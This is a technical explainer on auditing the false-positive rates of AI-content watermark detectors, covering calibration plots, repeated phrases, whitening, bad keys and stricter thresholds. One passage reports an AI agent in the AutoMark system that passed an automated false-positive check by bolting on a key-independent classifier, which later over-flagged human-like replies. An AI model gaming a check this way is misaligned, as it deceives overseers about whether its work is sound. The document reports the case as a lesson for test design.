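The Bonferroni correction and similar adjustments start from the p-value of each window or key, so they work only if that p-value is right. Detectors usually calculate it with a formula that depends on assumptions about unmarked content, and real texts and images can violate those assumptions. An auditor can check the formula by running the detector on unmarked content and comparing the nominal and measured false-positive rates at many thresholds. In the running example, a pilot test of 100,000 passages can reveal a faulty formula before the auditor collects almost two million passages for the final count.

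### Plotting measured against nominal rates

If a detector's p-values are right, 1% of unmarked passages have a p-value of 1% or less, 0.1% of them have a p-value of 0.1% or less, and so on. To check this at every level, the auditor draws a plot:

1. The auditor runs the detector on the unmarked passages and records each p-value.
2. For a series of nominal rates, such as 10%, 1% and 0.1%, the auditor calculates the share of passages with a p-value at or below that rate. This share is the measured rate.
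3. The auditor plots the nominal rate on the horizontal axis and the measured rate on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales, and adds the diagonal line on which the two are equal.

On linear axes, all rates below 1% would fall within the first hundredth of each axis. Logarithmic axes give every factor of ten the same space, so the step from one in 10,000 to one in 100,000 is as long as the step from 100% to 10%.

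A curve above the diagonal means that the detector flags more unmarked passages than its formula predicts. If the curve runs parallel to the diagonal, the formula is wrong by a constant factor. More often, the curve starts on the diagonal and rises above it as the nominal rate falls. The formula is then accurate at 1% but not at much lower rates, and its error at one in 100,000 is probably larger than at any rate the test could measure well. Some papers swap the axes, so a curve above the diagonal means that the detector flags fewer unmarked passages than predicted, as in Sander and colleagues' plots for TextSeal.

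The low end of the curve is noisy. With a million independent passages and a correct formula, the detector should flag about 100 at a nominal rate of one in 10,000, and 95% of the time the count will be between 81 and 120. At one in 100,000 it should flag about 10, and a count from 4 to 17 would not be unusual. Neighbouring points also tend to be too high or too low together, because every passage counted at the lower rate is counted again at the higher one. Several points in a row above the diagonal are therefore weaker evidence than they appear.

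Because scores are whole numbers, the curve has small steps. In the running example, a threshold of 163 green tokens gives a false-positive rate (FPR) of 7.2 per million and a threshold of 162 gives more than 10 per million, so no threshold gives exactly 10. Even a correct curve will therefore dip slightly below the diagonal between steps.

### Where the bell curve fails

The z-test that Kirchenbauer and colleagues used treats the green count as normally distributed. This approximation is good near the middle of the distribution and worse in the tail, especially for short passages or when the green list is small. With 50 tokens and a quarter of the vocabulary green, an unmarked passage has 12.5 green tokens on average, with a standard deviation of about 3.06. A z-score above 4 requires at least 25 green tokens. Under the normal approximation, the probability of that is about 3 in 100,000,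 but the true probability is about 12 in 100,000, even if the tokens' colours are independent.

The reason is skew. When a quarter of the vocabulary is green, the count has more room to rise above its average than to fall below it, so its upper tail is heavier than that of a symmetric bell curve. Scores in Aaronson's Gumbel-max scheme are skewed in the same direction. For 256 independent tokens, a z-test gives these actual false-positive rates:

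| Nominal rate | Half the vocabulary green | A quarter green | Gumbel-max |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.7 in 100,000 | 2.1 in 100,000 | 3.8 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | 0.6 in a million | 3.5 in a million | 6.2 in a million |

At a p-value threshold of one in a million, the Gumbel-max detector would produce six times as many false flags as its operator expected. A test at a threshold of 1% would hardly reveal this problem.

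This fault is easy to repair, because the exact distributions are known. For a green list that holds a share γ of the vocabulary, the probability of at least g green tokens among T is

p = Σ C(T, i) × γⁱ × (1 − γ)ᵀ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = g to T.

In a spreadsheet, this is 1−BINOM.DIST(g−1, T, γ, TRUE). For a Gumbel-max score s, the exact p-value is

p = Γ(T, s) / Γ(T),

where Γ(T, s) is the upper incomplete gamma function, or 1−GAMMA.DIST(s, T, 1, TRUE) in a spreadsheet. Fernandez and colleagues proposed both tests in their *Three Bricks* paper as replacements for the z-test. The running example already uses the exact binomial rate at its threshold of 163, so the bell curve does it no harm.

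### Why repeated phrases count only once

The exact tests still assume that each token provides new evidence. But when the preceding token determines the green list and a pair of tokens occurs 40 times in a passage, the second token is green all 40 times or red all 40 times. The detector counts these repeats as 40 independent observations instead of one.

Suppose that a 256-token form in the running example contains one such pair 40 times and that its other 216 tokens are all in different pairs. Half of all keys make the repeated token green. Under those keys, all 40 repeats count as green, and the form reaches the threshold if at least 123 of the other 216 tokens are also green, which happens about 2.4% of the time. Over all keys, the detector flags the form about 1.2% of the time, more than a thousand times the stated rate.

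Real text can be far more extreme. Fernandez and colleagues print part of an unmarked Wikipedia article about a genus of small insects called thrips. It is mostly a list, so the same line-break tokens recur throughout. The article had a p-value of 10⁻²¹ when a quarter of the vocabulary was green and the two preceding tokens determined each green list. The detector would have flagged it at any threshold an operator might reasonably choose.

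The detector can avoid this by ignoring repeats. Fernandez and colleagues tried two rules. The first skips a token if the same preceding tokens have already appeared in the passage. The second skips it only if those preceding tokens have already appeared followed by the same token. They prefer the second rule because it leaves more tokens to score and so catches more watermarked text. Kirchenbauer and colleagues had already described this rule but had not tested how much difference it made.

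The detector must then calculate the p-value from the number of tokens it scored, not the length of the passage. The form in the example has 217 different pairs, and at least 141 of them must be green for a p-value below one in 100,000. A detector that ignored repeats but kept the threshold of 163 would keep false positives below this limit but miss many watermarked forms. Very repetitive passages, like very short ones, can be impossible to flag. A passage with fewer than 17 different pairs cannot reach this p-value even if all of them are green.

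### What large checks on text have found

The first studies of watermarks for large language models checked the FPR on only about 500 unmarked texts. Fernandez and colleagues then tested 100,000 texts of 256 tokens from Wikipedia in several languages, each under 10 keys, which gave a million results for every setting.

With the z-test, the measured false-positive rates were far above the nominal ones for both the green-list and Gumbel-max schemes. In these schemes, the key and a fixed number of preceding tokens, called the context width, determine the pattern at each position. The gap shrank as the context width grew, because longer sequences recur less often. The researchers estimated that the z-test would need a context width well above 8 to be reliable. A context that wide makes the watermark fragile, since changing one word alters the pattern at every position that depends on it.

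Exact tests removed part of the gap, and ignoring repeats removed nearly all the rest. The measured rate stayed slightly too high only at a context width of zero, where one fixed green list applies everywhere. This is probably because ignoring repeats within a passage doesn't correct for words that are common in every passage. If the key happens to make "the" and "of" green, every English text scores slightly higher.

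The check strongly supports both repairs, but it provides weaker evidence about the very low rates at which the paper describes its control as close to perfect. At a nominal rate of one in a million, a million results should contain about one false positive, and these results came from only 100,000 different texts. Pooling results from 10 keys can also hide a bad key, so finding one requires a separate test.

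TextSeal, Meta's watermark, uses both repairs, and one version of its detector also gives some tokens more weight than others. A token carries hardly any watermark when the model had almost no choice of word, so the detector uses a small language model to estimate how much choice there was and weights each token between 0.1 and 1 accordingly. A weighted sum of Gumbel-max scores does not follow a simple gamma distribution. Its exact formula is numerically unstable, so the detector uses a gamma distribution with the same mean and variance. The check by Sander and colleagues on a million Wikipedia passages, which supported the unweighted version's formula down to about one in 10,000, also covered this version.

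Matching the mean and variance doesn't guarantee that the tail matches. With a single key and weights spread evenly between 0.1 and 1 over 256 independent tokens, the actual FPR at a nominal 1 in 100,000 would be about 1.2 in 100,000. That error is small, and Sander and colleagues measured no rate above the nominal one for either version. But a provider that advertises exactly 1 in 100,000 should leave a margin for it.

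Repetition is a larger problem in some languages. Wang and Li (2026), in *ByteMark*, describe a watermark that works on bytes, the units in which computers store text, so that one detector can check output from models with different tokenizers. Each byte gets a score between 0 and 1 that depends on the key and the preceding bytes, and the detector converts the average into a z-score. Wang and Li tested five collections of human text under five keys, once with repeats counted and once without. For the 1,500 Chinese texts, each cut to 400 characters, they found:

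| Threshold | Nominal rate | Repeats counted | Repeats ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| z above 2 | 2.28% | 5.1% | 1.9% |
| z above 3 | 0.135% | 1.31% | 0.08% |
| z above 4 | 0.003% | 0.48% | 0% |

With repeats counted, the measured rate was about twice the nominal rate at the first threshold and about 150 times the nominal rate at the last. The z-scores had a standard deviation of 1.33 instead of 1, but this alone doesn't explain the result. A normal distribution with that standard deviation would put only about 0.13% of texts above a z-score of 4, so some texts must have been much more repetitive than the rest. The problem was milder in German text and slight in the three English collections.

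Ignoring repeats brought every collection's false-positive rate back to between 1.9% and 2.4% at the first threshold. The zero in the bottom row proves little because the Chinese texts produced only 7,500 scores, of which about 0.2 should exceed 4 if the formula is right.

### Diagnosing a faulty formula

In the running example, the auditor should draw a separate curve for each kind of text. If the p-values are accurate, a pilot test of 100,000 unmarked passages should produce about 100 flags at a nominal rate of one in 1,000 and about 10 at one in 10,000. If it produces 150 flags at one in 1,000, chance is very unlikely to explain the excess.

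The auditor can then look for the cause by changing one thing at a time. If the curve returns to the diagonal when the detector ignores repeats, repetition was the cause. If the z-test and the exact test give different curves, the normal approximation contributed to the error. If the curve stays too high even when the detector ignores repeats and uses the exact test, this suggests that the key puts too many common words on the green list. The average share of green tokens in that kind of text should confirm it.

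A test on simulated data helps separate programming errors from wrong assumptions. The auditor feeds the scoring formula random colours that are independent and green half the time. If the measured false-positive rate is wrong on this data, the code or the formula contains an error. If the rate is wrong only on real text, the text breaks the formula's assumptions. Either way, the maker has to fix the detector before the final test on fresh passages.

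### Counting matching bits in images

Many audio and video detectors count matching bits, as image detectors do. If each of the n bits read from an unmarked item has an independent 50% chance of matching the key, the probability of at least k matches is

P = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed from i = k to n.

There are about 281 trillion possible 48-bit strings, and about 88 million of them agree with the key in at least 41 places, so a random string has a 0.31 in a million chance of matching that well. The chance of at least 40 matches is 1.7 in a million, so a detector limited to one false positive in a million must require 41. *The Stable Signature* (Fernandez, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) uses this threshold for its image watermark.

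An auditor should check whether a threshold means "at least" or "more than" that many matches. The Stable Signature paper defines its test as at least τ matches but prints a formula for the probability of more than τ. Its threshold of 41 is correct for the test as defined. Someone who used the printed formula to set the threshold would choose 40, and the test's actual FPR would be more than five times the one the formula gives.

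A bigger concern is that the bits may not behave like coin tosses. The network that reads them was trained to recover messages from watermarked images, and that training doesn't require it to return random bits for ordinary photographs. Photographs with large areas of sky, for example, may tend to produce the same bits. In Stable Signature, one bit was 1 for 95% of unmarked images before correction.

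Small biases in many bits raise the FPR far more than a large bias in one. If one bit agrees with the key 95% of the time and the other 47 are fair, the FPR at 41 matches rises from 0.31 to 0.51 in a million. If all 48 bits are independent and each agrees with the key 60% of the time, the FPR is about 127 in a million, or 400 times the nominal rate.

Correlation between bits similarly raises the false-positive rate, even without any bias. If the bits came in 24 pairs, and the two bits in each pair always matched or missed the key together, the detector would have 24 independent bits instead of 48. A false positive would then require at least 21 matching pairs, which happens 139 times in a million.

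*Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* (2025) measured both problems in three image detectors: TrustMark, VideoSeal, and Stable Signature without its correction. On a million unmarked images, each detector returned numbers that were biased, correlated or both. The false-positive rate averaged over 10 random keys still agreed with the formula. The researchers then deliberately chose the worst key, one that matched the detector's biases, and measured a rate of about one in 100 at a nominal rate of one in a million. Most keys will have a much smaller effect, but a good average over keys does not establish the rate for a particular key.

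### Whitening the extractor's output

The standard repair is called whitening. Before rounding to bits, the extractor returns a list of ordinary numbers, and the sign of each number decides whether the bit is 0 or 1. Whitening adjusts these numbers in three steps:

1. The maker runs the extractor on many unmarked images and calculates the average of each number, written as a list b, and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
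2. The maker factors the matrix as Σ = LLᵀ, where L is a triangular matrix and Lᵀ is its transpose.
3. For each new image, the detector replaces the extractor's output x with L⁻¹(x − b).

On the images used to calculate b and Σ, the new numbers average zero, have equal variances and are uncorrelated. Suppose one of the original numbers averaged 2 on ordinary photographs, so that its bit was almost always 1. Subtracting 2 makes positive and negative values about equally common, unless the values are strongly skewed.

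Whitening removes correlations between the numbers, but they can still depend on one another in more complicated ways, and may do so in exactly the rare images that have many matches. The correction also may not fit kinds of image other than those the maker calculated it from, because their averages may differ.

The second weakness appeared in the Stable Signature tests. Fernandez and colleagues calculated the whitening from ordinary photographs and tested it on 5,000 unmarked images from their own image generator. After whitening, the most biased bit was 1 in 68% of images, down from 95%, while simulated coin tosses gave a maximum of 52%. By itself, a bit that agrees with the key 68% of the time would raise the FPR by only about a quarter, but unmarked AI images need their own test.

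The main check of the false-positive rate compared the bits from 1.4 million ImageNet photographs with each of 10 random keys. The average measured rate matched the formula almost exactly at higher rates. Below one in a million, it was slightly lower than the nominal rate, so the formula was conservative there. But at a threshold of 41, the 14 million comparisons should yield only four or five false positives, too few to measure a small difference.

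*Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* applied whitening to all three detectors and checked the result on two collections of a million images, one of which had not been used to calculate the correction. After whitening, measured and nominal rates agreed down to about one in a million, even for the worst key. Again, the lowest part of the curve is based on about one expected flag per collection. The agreement is well within the paper's error bound, but for a million images that bound is about 0.14 percentage points at 95% confidence, more than a thousand times the one-in-a-million rate being checked. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) uses a similar procedure, with a million photographs, to compare image watermarks fairly.

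The Tree-Ring detector estimates the random noise from which a generator would have started and looks for a pattern in its Fourier transform, which describes the noise as a sum of waves. For real-valued noise, half of the transform mirrors the other half, so the original p-value formula counted the same evidence twice by including both halves. *Guidance Watermarking for Diffusion Models* fixed this, and the corrected p-values were accurate for simulated noise. They were still wrong for noise recovered from 1,300 real images, because that noise doesn't have the distribution that the formula assumes.

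### Analytic and observed evidence

Kazempourradi and colleagues applied bit-matching tests to images, audio and video in their October 2026 benchmark of openly licensed watermarks. They tested 25 image, 7 audio and 7 video configurations from 12 methods, where a configuration is a watermark at a particular strength. To check for false positives, they ran the detectors on 85 images, 46 audio clips and 6 video clips, all unmarked. The images were tested unchanged and after three kinds of ordinary processing, such as compression, and the audio clips unchanged and after two kinds. They counted all versions of an item as one source.

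The benchmark distinguishes expected-payload tests, which check whether enough bits match a message the verifier expects, from blind detectors, which check only whether an item seems to carry any message. For expected-payload tests, it uses thresholds with a nominal FPR of at most one in a million, such as 74 matching bits out of 100 for TrustMark or 167 out of 256 for PixelSeal.

TrustMark's false-positive rate varied greatly with the detection rule. Its blind detector found a valid message in at least one version of 5.9% to 15.3% of unmarked images, depending on the TrustMark variant. TrustMark uses an error-correcting code, which repairs a damaged message by changing a few bits to reach the nearest valid one. A random string is sometimes close enough to a valid message for this repair to succeed, and the detector then reports a watermark. Kazempourradi and colleagues found no false positives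 when they compared the same bits with the expected message instead.

They call the evidence for a detector "analytic" if it has an expected-payload test set at a false-positive rate of one in a million and no unmarked item reached that test's threshold. They call it "observed" if there is no such test and the blind detector flagged no unmarked items. The distinction is useful because the two kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. Analytic evidence gives a nominal rate, which depends on the assumption that the bits are fair and independent. Observed evidence doesn't need that assumption, but the number of items tested limits how low a rate it can establish. With no false positives, the upper end of the 95% interval is 4.2% for 85 images, 7.7% for 46 audio clips, and 46% for six video clips.

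The researchers also compared each unmarked image with 50 unrelated messages, which gave 17,000 comparisons for most image detectors. None reached a threshold. For PixelSeal, the highest count was 158 matching bits against a threshold of 167, and the counts followed the expected distribution closely. But these comparisons reuse the same 85 images, and averaging over random messages can hide a bias toward one particular message. Kazempourradi and colleagues acknowledge that the match with the expected distribution can't prove the bits are independent.

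Watermarks with a 16-bit message cannot use the analytic route. Even if the detector requires every bit to match, an unmarked clip has a one in 65,536 chance of passing, or about 15 in a million. That rate exceeds both a limit of one in a million and the running example's limit of one in 100,000. A message needs at least 20 bits to reach one in a million, and at that length a single misread bit causes a miss. The audio watermarks AudioSeal and WavMark carry 16 bits, so the evidence for them comes from their blind detectors, which flagged none of the 46 unmarked clips. That is a good sign, but it doesn't establish even the benchmark's looser target of one in 1,000. No formula gives the blind detectors' thresholds, so an operator must set them from unmarked recordings.

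An audit must run the same software on the same kind of hardware as the deployed service. In the benchmark, two types of processor could read different bits from the same file because they converted its colours slightly differently. Such differences are probably harmless for most images, but they can change the result for an image close to the threshold.

### What Google has published about SynthID for images

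In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe the system that Google had used to mark more than ten billion images and video frames. They judge a watermark by its true-positive rate at a fixed, low FPR. To compare SynthID-O, the variant for partners, with other watermarks, they calibrated every model to an FPR of 0.1% and then measured how often each missed watermarked images after edits. This shows which watermark survives edits best at that FPR, but it doesn't test a formula for much lower rates, because the threshold comes from calibration.

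In their paper, Gowal and colleagues give a reason to want lower rates. They expect detectors to check most of the content people share on the web, and so to run far more often than the software that adds the watermark.

SynthID-Image treats detection and the hidden message as separate problems, so the bit-matching formula for a message may not describe its detection decision. Gowal and colleagues also note that a deployed system requires a decision about when to abstain. An auditor has to decide in advance how to count abstentions. If a detector abstains on 20% of unmarked images, its FPR is 25% higher among the images it judges than among all images submitted. Anyone publishing an FPR should therefore say which of the two it is and how often the detector abstained.

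## Testing the key that will be used

The false-positive rate predicted by a detector's formula can be right on average over all possible keys but wrong for the one key that a provider uses. Suppose that one key in ten makes the detector flag 10% of human text, while the other nine never flag any. The average false-positive rate is then 1%. A provider that advertises this rate but draws a single key and applies it to everyone's text has a one in ten chance of flagging ten times as much human writing as advertised.

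*AutoMark* (Gloaguen, Staab and Vechev, 2026) gives a deliberately naive example. The key sorts the vocabulary at random into 100 classes, and the detector flags any text whose last token falls in the first class. For any given text, only about one key in 100 makes the detector flag it. But if a key happens to put the full stop in the first class, the detector flags most human writing.

### Marginal, conditional and PAC-validity

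Let F(k) be the FPR with key k when the operator sets the nominal rate to a. Dao and colleagues distinguish three promises a provider might make about F(k).

Marginal validity means that the average of F(k) over randomly drawn keys is at most a. Conditional validity means that F(k) is at most a for the key in use, and its formal definition requires this of practically every key the provider could draw. PAC-validity, named after the machine learning theory term "probably approximately correct", lies between the two. It means that F(k) exceeds a limit a′ for at most a share d of keys.

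The detector with one bad key in ten is marginally valid at 1%. It is also PAC-valid with a′ = 1% and d = 10%, so the provider at least knows that there is a 10% chance of drawing a bad key.

Most watermark formulas are designed for marginal validity, often in a stronger form called pointwise validity, under which at most a share a of keys flags any given text. Even the full-stop detector meets this condition. Pointwise validity is attractive because it needs no assumption about how people write, only that the key is random and independent of the text.

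### What pooling over keys measures

*Three Bricks*, by Fernandez and colleagues, pooled a million results from 10 keys, so its check measured the average FPR across keys and gives little information about any one key. If nine keys had an FPR of one in 100,000 and the tenth had five in 100,000, the pooled rate would be 1.4 in 100,000. A million results would then contain about 14 false positives instead of 10, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Also, if one key in ten is bad, about 35% of samples of ten keys contain no bad key.

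A researcher who has already run the detector can draw one curve per key without running it again. The pooled curve remains useful for finding faults that all keys share. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models with Learned Foresight and Balanced Bands* (2026), which concerns models that don't have to write from left to right, describes a learned word list that does not depend on the key and makes 28% to 31% of human text green instead of the intended 25%. The formula's p-values are therefore too small under every key. In a passage of 256 units, even a green rate of 28% would raise the FPR from a nominal 1% to about 12%.

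Gloaguen and colleagues ran into a similar problem. Their system lets AI agents invent text watermarks and tests each one automatically. An early version checked the FPR with one fixed key on 5,000 English web texts written by people. One agent passed by adding an ordinary AI-text classifier to its watermark test, and the combined detector later flagged 31% of unwatermarked chatbot replies when its FPR was supposed to be 1%. The classifier ignores the key, so it flags the same texts whatever the key is. The final version of the system therefore tests each of 200 fixed texts under 20,000 random keys, which exposes any text that is flagged under too many keys. A separate test looks for bad keys.

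### How a key goes wrong

In the running example, the green lists that follow words like "the" and "of" have a large effect on scores, because these words precede a large share of all English tokens. If a key's green list after "the" happens to contain many common nouns, nearly every English text scores slightly higher. A key that puts those nouns on the red list lowers nearly every score. These effects cancel when averaged over keys, but the provider has only one key.

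Using exact tests and ignoring repeats doesn't solve this, because a pair of tokens that occurs only once in a passage may still occur in many passages.

In *How Good is Post-Hoc Watermarking With Language Model Rephrasing?*, Fernandez, Sander and colleagues (2025) describe a key that moves the green share of unmarked text from 50% to 50.5%. For unmarked documents with 100,000 different pairs of tokens, this small bias would raise the average score by 3.2 standard deviations. The detector would then flag about 80% of them at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%.

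With a wider context, such as the four preceding tokens, hardly any sequence occurs often enough to change the scores of a whole collection. The exceptions are sequences from licence headers, templates and standard clauses.

Other watermarks have their own common patterns, such as the biased bits that image watermark extractors read from unmarked images. GaussMark, a text watermark, adds random noise to some of the model's weights and uses the noise as the key. Its detector compares the noise with the direction in which each text would push those weights in training. Human texts push the weights in partly the same direction as one another, so a key that points that way raises most of their scores.

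### What a thousand keys showed

Dao and colleagues drew 1,000 random keys for each watermark and measured each key's FPR on collections of up to 10,000 items, at a nominal FPR of 1%. They called a key bad if its measured FPR exceeded 1.5%. With 10,000 items, the measured FPR of a key whose true FPR is 1% would exceed 1.5% by chance less than once in 1,000 tests.

These are the shares of bad keys on texts of 1,000 tokens, with thresholds from each watermark's formula:

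| Watermark | Preceding tokens used | Ordinary web text | Python code | Worst of 11 collections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 1 | 9.6% | 7.5% | 14.7% (patents) |
| Gumbel-max | 1 | 10.4% | 11.0% | 14.7% (court opinions) |
| TextSeal | 1 | 9.1% | 10.9% | 14.2% (court opinions) |
| GaussMark | None | 2.4% | 2.5% | 17.1% (chat logs) |
| SynthID-Text, mean score | 4 | 0% | 3.8% | 5.1% (web pages on one topic) |
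| textGrain, rebuilt | 4 | 0% | 4.4% | 4.5% (web pages on one topic) |

The average false-positive rate over keys did not exceed 1% in any of these tests, so all six watermarks would have passed a pooled check. The clearest case is GaussMark, whose formula is exact over keys for every text, yet about one key in six was bad on chat logs. The textGrain figures come from a detector the researchers rebuilt, and OpenAI's own may behave differently.

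To test whether common phrases were the cause, the researchers changed only the context width. With one preceding token as context, 11.8% of keys for a simplified green-list detector were bad on ordinary web text and 8.1% were bad on code. With four, none were bad on web text, but 1.6% were still bad on code. For Gumbel-max, the share of bad keys fell from 10.4% to zero on web text and from 11.0% to 2.7% on code. The average FPR stayed the same.

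The context width also affected whether a key with a high FPR on one collection had a high FPR on others. With one preceding token, the average correlation between a key's FPRs on two collections was about one third, and collections that shared more four-token phrases shared more bad keys. With four preceding tokens, the correlation was practically zero. A provider that uses a narrow context can therefore learn something about its key from any large English collection, but one that uses a wide context has to test the key on particular kinds of repetitive text.

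Widening the context makes the watermark easier to remove. If an editor replaces 30% of tokens at random, about 49% of positions keep their pattern when the pattern depends on a token and the one before it, but only about 17% do when it depends on a token and the four before it.

Image detectors had bad keys too. For Stable Signature, the share of bad keys ranged from 8.0% on everyday photographs to 11.9% on AI-generated images. For VideoSeal, it was 0.4% on everyday photographs and 4.3% on chest X-rays. Tree-Ring had no bad keys on everyday photographs, but 4.3% were bad on X-rays and 4.8% on web page screenshots, even though its average FPR there was below half the nominal rate.

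Gloaguen and colleagues found bad keys two months earlier with a different test. They drew 1,000 keys, scored 20,000 texts of 512 tokens with each, and rejected a watermark if clearly more than 5% of its keys exceeded the nominal false-positive rate. Gumbel-max and SynthID-Text failed, although both used three preceding tokens. TextSeal passed, also with three preceding tokens, but Dao and colleagues tested it with one. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement over TextSeal. The mixtures of text also differed. Gloaguen and colleagues drew half of their texts from Wikipedia in ten languages, so a key that did badly in only one language could still look acceptable.

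### From 1% to one in 100,000

The main results are for nominal rates of 1% and 5%, far from the running example's limit. Dao and colleagues also found bad keys for text watermarks at every other level they tried, but 10,000 items are too few to tell us much about an FPR of one in 100,000. Gloaguen and colleagues tested rates as low as 0.1%, at which 20,000 texts should produce 20 flags. They treated a key as suspicious only if it produced at least 32 flags, so a key with an FPR 50% above the nominal rate would often go unnoticed.

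A rough model suggests how far false-positive rates will vary between keys at lower nominal rates. Suppose each key shifts every web page's score by a fixed amount, which varies between keys with a standard deviation of 0.14 on the z scale, and that the formula is exact on average. At a nominal rate of 1%, about 10% of keys will then have false-positive rates above 1.5 times nominal, and at 5%, about 6% will. The measured shares for green lists on ordinary web text were 9.6% and 6.4%, so the model fits fairly well. At a nominal rate of one in 100,000, the same shifts would put about 17% of keys above 1.5 times nominal and 8% above twice nominal.

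Those figures are for 1,000 tokens. At 256 tokens the shift should be about half as large, so roughly 7% of keys would have a false-positive rate above 1.5 in 100,000, and 1% would have a rate above 2 in 100,000. In the running example, then, a bad key would probably raise the rate only modestly on ordinary prose. The model doesn't cover forms and templates, where a key could raise it much more.

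Measuring this directly would take a large but feasible experiment. To expect 100 false positives per key, as Dao and colleagues did at a 1% false-positive rate, a researcher would need 10 million independent passages from each kind of text. Testing 1,000 keys on the same passages would take 10 billion detector runs for each kind of text, or 2.56 trillion tokens. One processor core scoring ten million tokens a second would finish in three days. Collecting the passages would be the hard part, although random keys avoid the problem of contamination.

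The number of keys tested also limits the conclusion. *DenMark* (2026) sets its watermark's thresholds from samples of unmarked text and reports the FPR of each of 100 keys at a nominal 1%. The averages for two models were 0.61% and 0.63%, and the worst keys reached 0.96% and 0.98%. This is a good result, and reporting the rate for each key is useful, but by the rule of three, up to 3% of all keys could still exceed 1%.

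### A threshold that holds for nearly every key

A provider can protect itself against an unlucky key without testing any keys by running the detector at a stricter nominal rate. If the formula is marginally valid and the provider sets the nominal rate to a′ × d, the average FPR over all keys is at most a′ × d. By Markov's inequality, at most a share d of keys can then have an FPR above a′, because a larger share would by itself push the average above a′ × d.

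For example, a detector with a nominal FPR of 0.01% has an average FPR of at most 0.01% across its keys, so at most 1% of those keys can have an FPR above 1%.

Gloaguen and colleagues published this result first, in September 2026. They let 5% of keys be bad, and so multiply every p-value by 20. Dao and colleagues credit them and add a way to reach a single advertised rate a, by requiring a′ + d to be at most a. A newly drawn key is bad with probability at most d, and a good one flags at most a share a′ of unmarked items, so the total risk of a false flag is at most a. The product a′ × d is largest when both are a/2, and the detector then runs at

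a²/4.

For an advertised 1%, this is 0.0025%, or one in 40,000.

No looser rate gives the same guarantee for every marginally valid detector. For example, a share q of keys could produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and q, while the other keys produce p-values spread evenly between q and 1. Over all keys, every text's p-value is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the formula is exact. But at a nominal rate t below q, keys in the first group flag a share t/q of all texts. If t is slightly above a′ × d, some q slightly above d makes t/q exceed a′. Setting q = 10% and t = 1% gives the example of one bad key in ten.

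The guarantee holds only if the formula is right on average, so the operator must first correct for skewed scores and repeated phrases. It doesn't cover detectors without a formula, such as SynthID's Bayesian detector. In the same study, thresholds set from a sample of web text often failed on other kinds of text. The guarantee also applies to only one kind of content at a time. If up to a share d of keys is bad on prose and up to a share d is bad on code, up to 2d may be bad on at least one of the two. To keep the total share at d across the eight kinds of text in the running example's audit, the nominal rate would have to be eight times stricter.

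In experiments by Dao and colleagues, the stricter threshold left no bad keys for any watermark with a formula. This is weaker confirmation than it sounds, because they still counted a key as bad only if its false-positive rate was above 1.5%, which is 600 times the detector's nominal rate at the stricter threshold.

### What the protection costs

On texts of 1,000 tokens, moving from 1% to one in 40,000 lowered the TPR as follows:

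| Watermark | TPR at 1% | TPR at 1 in 40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| textGrain, rebuilt | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Green list | 99.8% | 99.3% |
| TextSeal | 99.1% | 97.6% |
| Gumbel-max | 98.6% | 95.3% |
| SynthID-Text, mean score | 97.8% | 93.4% |
| GaussMark | 99.4% | 89.4% |

The three image watermarks lost at most 0.1 percentage points. The text watermarks differed partly because different models wrote the texts. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote all of them, the loss at 1,000 tokens was small for every text watermark.

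The TPR falls much more for short passages. With the watermark strength assumed in the running example, the same change would cut it from 99% to 78% at 256 tokens, and from 51% to about 3% at 64 tokens.

At an advertised one in 100,000, the rule gives a nominal rate of 2.5 in 100 billion. That is a z of about 6.6, or 181 green tokens out of 256. Only about 3% of watermarked passages would reach it. Much of this cost comes from the demand that a bad key be as rare as a false flag, since d is then one in 200,000. A provider that accepts a larger risk of drawing a bad key can keep far more detections:

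| Share of keys that may exceed the FPR limit | FPR limit for the other keys | Nominal rate | Green tokens needed out of 256 | TPR at 256 tokens | TPR at 512 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | None | 1 in 100,000 | 163 | 70% | over 99% |
| 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 5 in 10 million | 168 | 44% | 98% |
| 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 170 | 34% | 95% |
| 1 in 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 | 2.5 in 100 billion | 181 | 3% | 58% |

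Even the 5% row may be more cautious than real keys require. Gloaguen and colleagues found that multiplying the p-values by 1.08 or less was enough to pass their tests for all but one of the 52 watermarks the agents had submitted. The guaranteed factor of 20 lowered TPR on paraphrased text by an average of 16 percentage points. But they measured the smaller corrections at rates from 0.1% to 5%, and their test does not detect small excesses in the false-positive rate, so their results do not support using a factor of 1.08 at a rate of one in 100,000.

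### Screening the provider's own key

If the detector passes the audit's 12-flag test with the provider's deployed key, that confirms the false-positive limit for this key on the kind of text tested, and the share of bad keys in general no longer matters. An outsider can test the deployed key without knowing it by sending passages to the provider's live detector, but not by running the published code with random keys.

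If the key passes, testing it does not reduce the number of detections. But the test covers only the kinds of content it includes, while the Markov argument also applies to content that nobody has collected. The two methods can be combined by testing the key and using a moderately stricter threshold to guard against false positives on text that the test missed.

A provider can improve its chances by screening several keys before the full count:

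1. The provider draws perhaps 20 random keys and calculates the average green share of each on 10,000 unmarked passages from every kind of text. Chance moves this average by only about 0.03 percentage points.
2. It discards any key whose green share is more than 0.1 points above 50% on any kind of text. A bias of that size would raise the FPR by about 15% in the running example.
3. It picks one of the remaining keys at random and runs the full counting test on new passages.

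The average can't reveal a rare form or template that scores very high, so the provider still needs the last step.

Fernandez and colleagues used far fewer texts to screen keys in their 2025 paper. For each watermark and tokenizer, they tried 50 keys on 100 unmarked texts of 800 characters and kept the key whose p-values were spread most evenly between 0 and 1. The chosen keys typically scored 0.99 out of 1 on a standard test of evenness, but if all 50 keys had been perfect, the best would have scored about 0.98 by luck alone. In most cases, the average p-value varied between keys with a standard deviation of 0.030 to 0.044, and chance would produce 0.029 with 100 texts. Most of the differences the screening found were therefore probably noise.

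In a much stronger second check, they ran the chosen keys on 1.5 million Wikipedia documents, averaging 715 tokens, and report that the measured rates matched the formula. At a false-positive rate of one in 100,000, that many documents should produce about 15 flags, enough to reveal a badly biased key on encyclopedia text.

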